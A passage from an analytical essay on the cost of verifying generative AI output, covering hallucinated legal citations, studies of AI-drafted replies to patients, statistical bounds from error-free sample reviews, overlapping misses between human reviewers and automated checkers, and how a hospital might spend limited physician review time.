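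*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, replies that lawyers already verify everything, including memos by junior colleagues, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from a blank page. It also notes that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long lawyers take. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience answered in the comments that AI does add work. He or she said that lawyers must now spend time establishing that some cases do not exist, which was unnecessary when traditional research led them to real cases, and must also look for what the model left out. Looking for omissions seems the most serious addition, because it can mean repeating the research.

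A randomised trial, the second with law students, supports the optimists. Its published version, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI raised productivity in five of six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. If the whole gain came as saved time, ten hours of work would take between 4 hours 20 minutes and 6 hours 40 minutes. A lawyer with 25 citations could then spend an extra 8 to 14 minutes on each before using up the time saved. The students' times already include any checking they chose to do, but they faced no sanctions for a false citation and may have checked less than a lawyer should.

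Checking may be worthwhile overall but not for the person who has to do it. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-written briefs because sanctions, malpractice claims and lost reputation make skipping the check more expensive. Fines alone are too small to do that. Reading 60 cases at ten minutes each would cost $5,750 at the hourly rate the court accepted in *Flycatcher*, while the expected fine in the earlier example was $150. Internal rules don't guarantee checking either. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations even though the firm's written policy required independent verification.

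When a check is missing, other people have to correct the output. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint, argues that productivity studies overlook this work by judges, clients and colleagues because they measure only the person using the AI. In *Flycatcher*, for example, the fee award was worth about 68 hours of the reporting lawyer's time.

### Drafted replies to patients

Medicine has better measurements, mostly for replies to patients' messages. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth gathered 146,000 primary care messages with the clinicians' replies. They used about 144,000 of these pairs to train models and tested the drafts on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages.

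The researchers estimated how much editing a draft would need by having a judge model compare it with a clinician's reply. The judge looked for each of the clinician's sentences in the draft, then counted missing content as additions and unmatched draft content as deletions. The researchers combined the two counts into one score, which they interpreted as the share of editing saved. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what a good reply covers, would save 26%, and a small open model they had trained for the task would save 25%.

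These low figures partly reflect differences between clinicians. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it would have saved only 24%. By this measure, Gemini's drafts were about as useful as a colleague's, but the researchers compared clinicians on only 40 of the 100 partly synthetic messages used to test Gemini. The score also treats adding and deleting as equal work, although deleting a sentence is much faster than writing one. Gemini's drafts contained 43% of what the clinician wanted to write, but only 20% of the draft's content matched the clinician's reply. A clinician who deletes quickly might therefore save more than 26% of the typing, but would first have to read a lot of unwanted text.

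Some of the differences matter for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies, while the small open models did so in 2% when given no special instructions. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took medication for acid reflux and had persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, but her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer can't fix such a draft by correcting its sentences, because the right reply has to begin with a question the draft didn't consider.

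Seegmiller and colleagues did not measure how long anyone took, despite headlines about lost time. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) measured time in a study of 10,679 replies by 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health in 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get access to drafts either immediately or three weeks later. The other 70 physicians worked without drafts.

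| Measure | Change with AI drafts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading before starting a reply | +21.8% | +5.2% to +41.0% |
| Time from starting the reply to sending it | −5.9% | −16.6% to +6.2% |
| Length of the reply | +17.9% | +10.1% to +26.2% |

Before it had the drafts, the first group typically spent 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds replying. The changes therefore amount to about six more seconds of reading and four fewer seconds of writing, though the drop in writing time could be due to chance.

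The extra reading may have been useful checking. One draft included an offer to prescribe the dose that a pharmacy had in stock. The physician kept the draft's friendly remarks but warned that the dose was fairly high and that the patient could not split it. However, reading the patient's message and the draft together typically took about 31 seconds, which leaves little time to check the patient's record.

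Clinicians have to read every draft, but a draft saves them writing only if they use it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by Garcia and colleagues in which clinicians used 20% of drafts. If each draft takes six seconds to read, each one used must save more than 30 seconds of writing to make up for the time spent reading them all. Garcia and colleagues found no change in reading or writing time, though clinicians reported a lighter task load and less exhaustion. Using drafts more often may not be enough to save time. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians at a hospital outside the English-speaking world started from the draft for 58% of messages. They wrote faster when they kept much of the draft, but longer reading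 cancelled the saving.

These pilots used models from 2023 and 2024, and drafts from newer models may need fewer corrections. But even a better draft takes time to check properly, because the reviewer has to read it and compare it with the record.

### How many clean reviews show that errors are rare

An organisation that cannot check everything can review a random sample. If a share p of outputs is wrong, the chance that n random outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n reviews that find no errors, the organisation can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n.

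To show that fewer than one output in 1,000 is wrong, reviewers need to check 3,000 outputs and find no errors. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours of expert time. The judge model that scored clinical summaries in 22 seconds each would take about 18 hours.

Both figures assume that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches only a share r of errors, n clean reviews bound the error rate at 3/(r × n). Physicians in the simulated inbox caught about a third of the errors. At that rate, the hospital would need 9,000 clean reviews, or 1,500 hours.

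A judge model also raises false alarms. At the Mayo Clinic judge's false-alarm rate of 5.4%, it would wrongly flag about 160 of 3,000 correct outputs. Physicians would need another 27 hours to review them, which is longer than the model takes to run.

A good system can easily fail this test. If one output in 2,000 is wrong, which is half the target error rate, the chance that all 3,000 reviewed outputs are correct is only 22%. If reviewers find one error, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the hospital needs roughly 4,700 reviews in total to support the same claim.

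The result applies only to the system and the kinds of cases that the reviewers sampled. A hospital that discharges 100 patients a day could collect 3,000 summaries in a month. A practice that produces 20 a week would need almost three years, and its supplier would probably replace the model before then. Reviewers cannot reach 3,000 faster by counting the 30 claims in each of 100 summaries as separate outputs, because errors cluster in particular documents.

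### Two checks together

Suppose a program misses 20% of errors and a human reviewer misses 60%. If the two miss errors independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of them. If the reviewer also misses everything the program misses, the combined miss rate is 20%, so the reviewer catches no additional errors. The separate miss rates cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

Misses can overlap even if the program and the reviewer work in completely different ways, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard:

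| Errors | Program misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Hard half | 35% | 90% | 31.5% |
| All | 20% | 60% | 16.5% |

Within each half the misses are independent, but 16.5% of all errors get past both checks, not 12%. Nearly all of these are hard ones, such as a missing recommendation or a misread holding.

How the two checks are arranged can increase the overlap. If the reviewer sees that the program has passed a document and reads it less carefully, the reviewer's miss rate for those documents may rise from 60% to 80%, and the combined rate from 12% to 16%. Hiding the program's result until the reviewer has finished would avoid this, but the reviewer would lose the program's guidance on where to look.

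Adding checks also adds false alarms. If the program wrongly flags 5% of correct documents and the reviewer wrongly flags 10%, together they flag up to 15%. An organisation could act only when both flag a document, which would reduce false alarms to 0.5% if the two checks are independent. It would then miss 68% of the errors, more than either check misses alone.

If a program and a reviewer check the same documents separately, an organisation can estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the program finds 40 errors, the reviewer finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. The program has found 80% of the errors the reviewer found. If it has also found 80% of all errors, there are 50 in total, and both checks missed six. But if the reviewer notices only errors that are also easy for the program to find, all 20 will be on the program's list. The same calculation will then give an estimate of zero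 missed errors, although there may be ten.

### Errors that clinicians and models share

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) examines this problem for a clinician and a model diagnosing the same patients. The paper presents no new data, but the studies it cites suggest that overlapping errors are common. Across a million tests in a 1986 software experiment, 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than expected by chance. In breast screening, lesions that are difficult for radiologists also tend to be difficult for AI.

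Zöller and colleagues compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases and found that physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. A human reviewer may therefore add more to a model's check than a second model would, as long as the human judges the case independently.

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure the overlap before it adopts a tool. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, and evaluators compare both answers with a reference standard. Each case falls into one of four groups. The paper gives this hypothetical result for 1,000 cases:

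| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. The paper's suggested rule is to reject a tool if the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is above a limit such as 1.2, with a stricter limit for serious harm. The hospital would then repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, because seeing its answer may change theirs.

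The four counts would be very useful, but the suggested limit seems too strict. By the paper's calculation, a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The ratio can also hide a large benefit. In the example, the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong, so it could help correct 84% of the clinician's errors. A hospital that rejected the tool because of the ratio would lose that benefit. It would do better to weigh the errors the model could help correct against the errors it could introduce and the work of settling disagreements.

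Amoei and colleagues recommend sending every disagreement to an independent second clinician. In the example, one party is right and the other wrong in 140 cases. Reviewing these at ten minutes each would take the second clinician about 23 hours per 1,000 patients.

The audit measures diagnoses, and diagnosing a patient independently is a different task from reading a finished draft. To adapt the audit to discharge summaries, a hospital could plant known errors in drafts, have the program and the physicians check the drafts separately, and count the errors that both miss.

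### Where to spend expert time

Reviewing every output gives the reviewer a chance to catch every error, but with limited time the reviewer has to read quickly. Reviewing a random sample catches few errors and is mainly useful for estimating how many there are. Choosing cases by risk focuses review on the patients or clients who could be harmed most, such as people who take blood thinners, but someone has to know in advance which cases are risky.

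Disagreement between two independent answers is a good guide to errors. In the hypothetical audit, the clinician is wrong in 80 of the 140 disagreements (57%), compared with 9.5% of all cases. But the 15 errors shared by the clinician and the model may not show up as disagreements, so the hospital also needs to sample cases where the two agree.

Amoei and colleagues propose that reviewers check cases with warning signs instead of a fixed share of all cases. Some signs concern the model's output, such as unsupported citations or answers that change when the model runs again, and others concern the patient, such as a rare or urgent condition. They acknowledge that nobody has yet compared this approach with uniform review in practice.

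Lawyers have less freedom to choose. Williams lists five options when verification is expensive: decline the task, do without the tool, use it only for the parts the lawyer can check, verify everything, or verify part and accept the remaining risk. *Park v. Kim* rules out the last option for cases cited in a federal filing, because the lawyer must read them all. A firm can still sample internal work, such as summaries of a client's documents, and use automated flags to decide which cited cases a second lawyer should review.

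### A hospital with 50 hours a month

Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 AI-drafted discharge summaries a month and can pay for 50 hours of extra physician review. The following assumptions are illustrative:

- Forty of the summaries (4%) contain one serious error each.
- A ten-minute review with the patient's record open catches two thirds of these errors, and a three-minute read catches one third.
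- A quarter of the patients are at high risk because of their medication or planned follow-up, and their summaries contain half of the errors.
- An automated checker has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, for high-risk and other patients alike.

The calculation leaves out errors that the treating physicians catch themselves before signing.

| Use of the 50 hours | Summaries reviewed | Serious errors caught, of 40 |
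|---|---|---|
| Read everything for three minutes | 1,000 | 13 |
| Review a random sample for ten minutes each | 300 | 8 |
| Review all high-risk patients, then 50 others | 300 | 14 |
| Review everything the checker flags, then some high-risk patients and a small random sample | 300 | 23 |

In the last plan, the checker flags 128 summaries, 32 of them correctly, and the physicians spend about 21 hours reviewing them all. They then review 50 random summaries that the checker passed and 122 more from high-risk patients. Of the 23 errors caught, 21 are in the flagged summaries.

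The 50 random reviews catch an error only about once every three months. They are still worth about eight hours a month because they are the hospital's only unbiased evidence of what the checker misses. If they began to find an error every month, the hospital would know that the checker had become less reliable or the drafts had changed.

How many errors the plan catches depends on the checker's recall, which the hospital would have to measure on its own summaries. At 40% recall, the plan would catch about 17 errors, slightly more than reviewing high-risk patients first would. If recall fell to about 20%, the flagged summaries would be no more likely to contain an error than those of high-risk patients, and the hospital could drop the checker.
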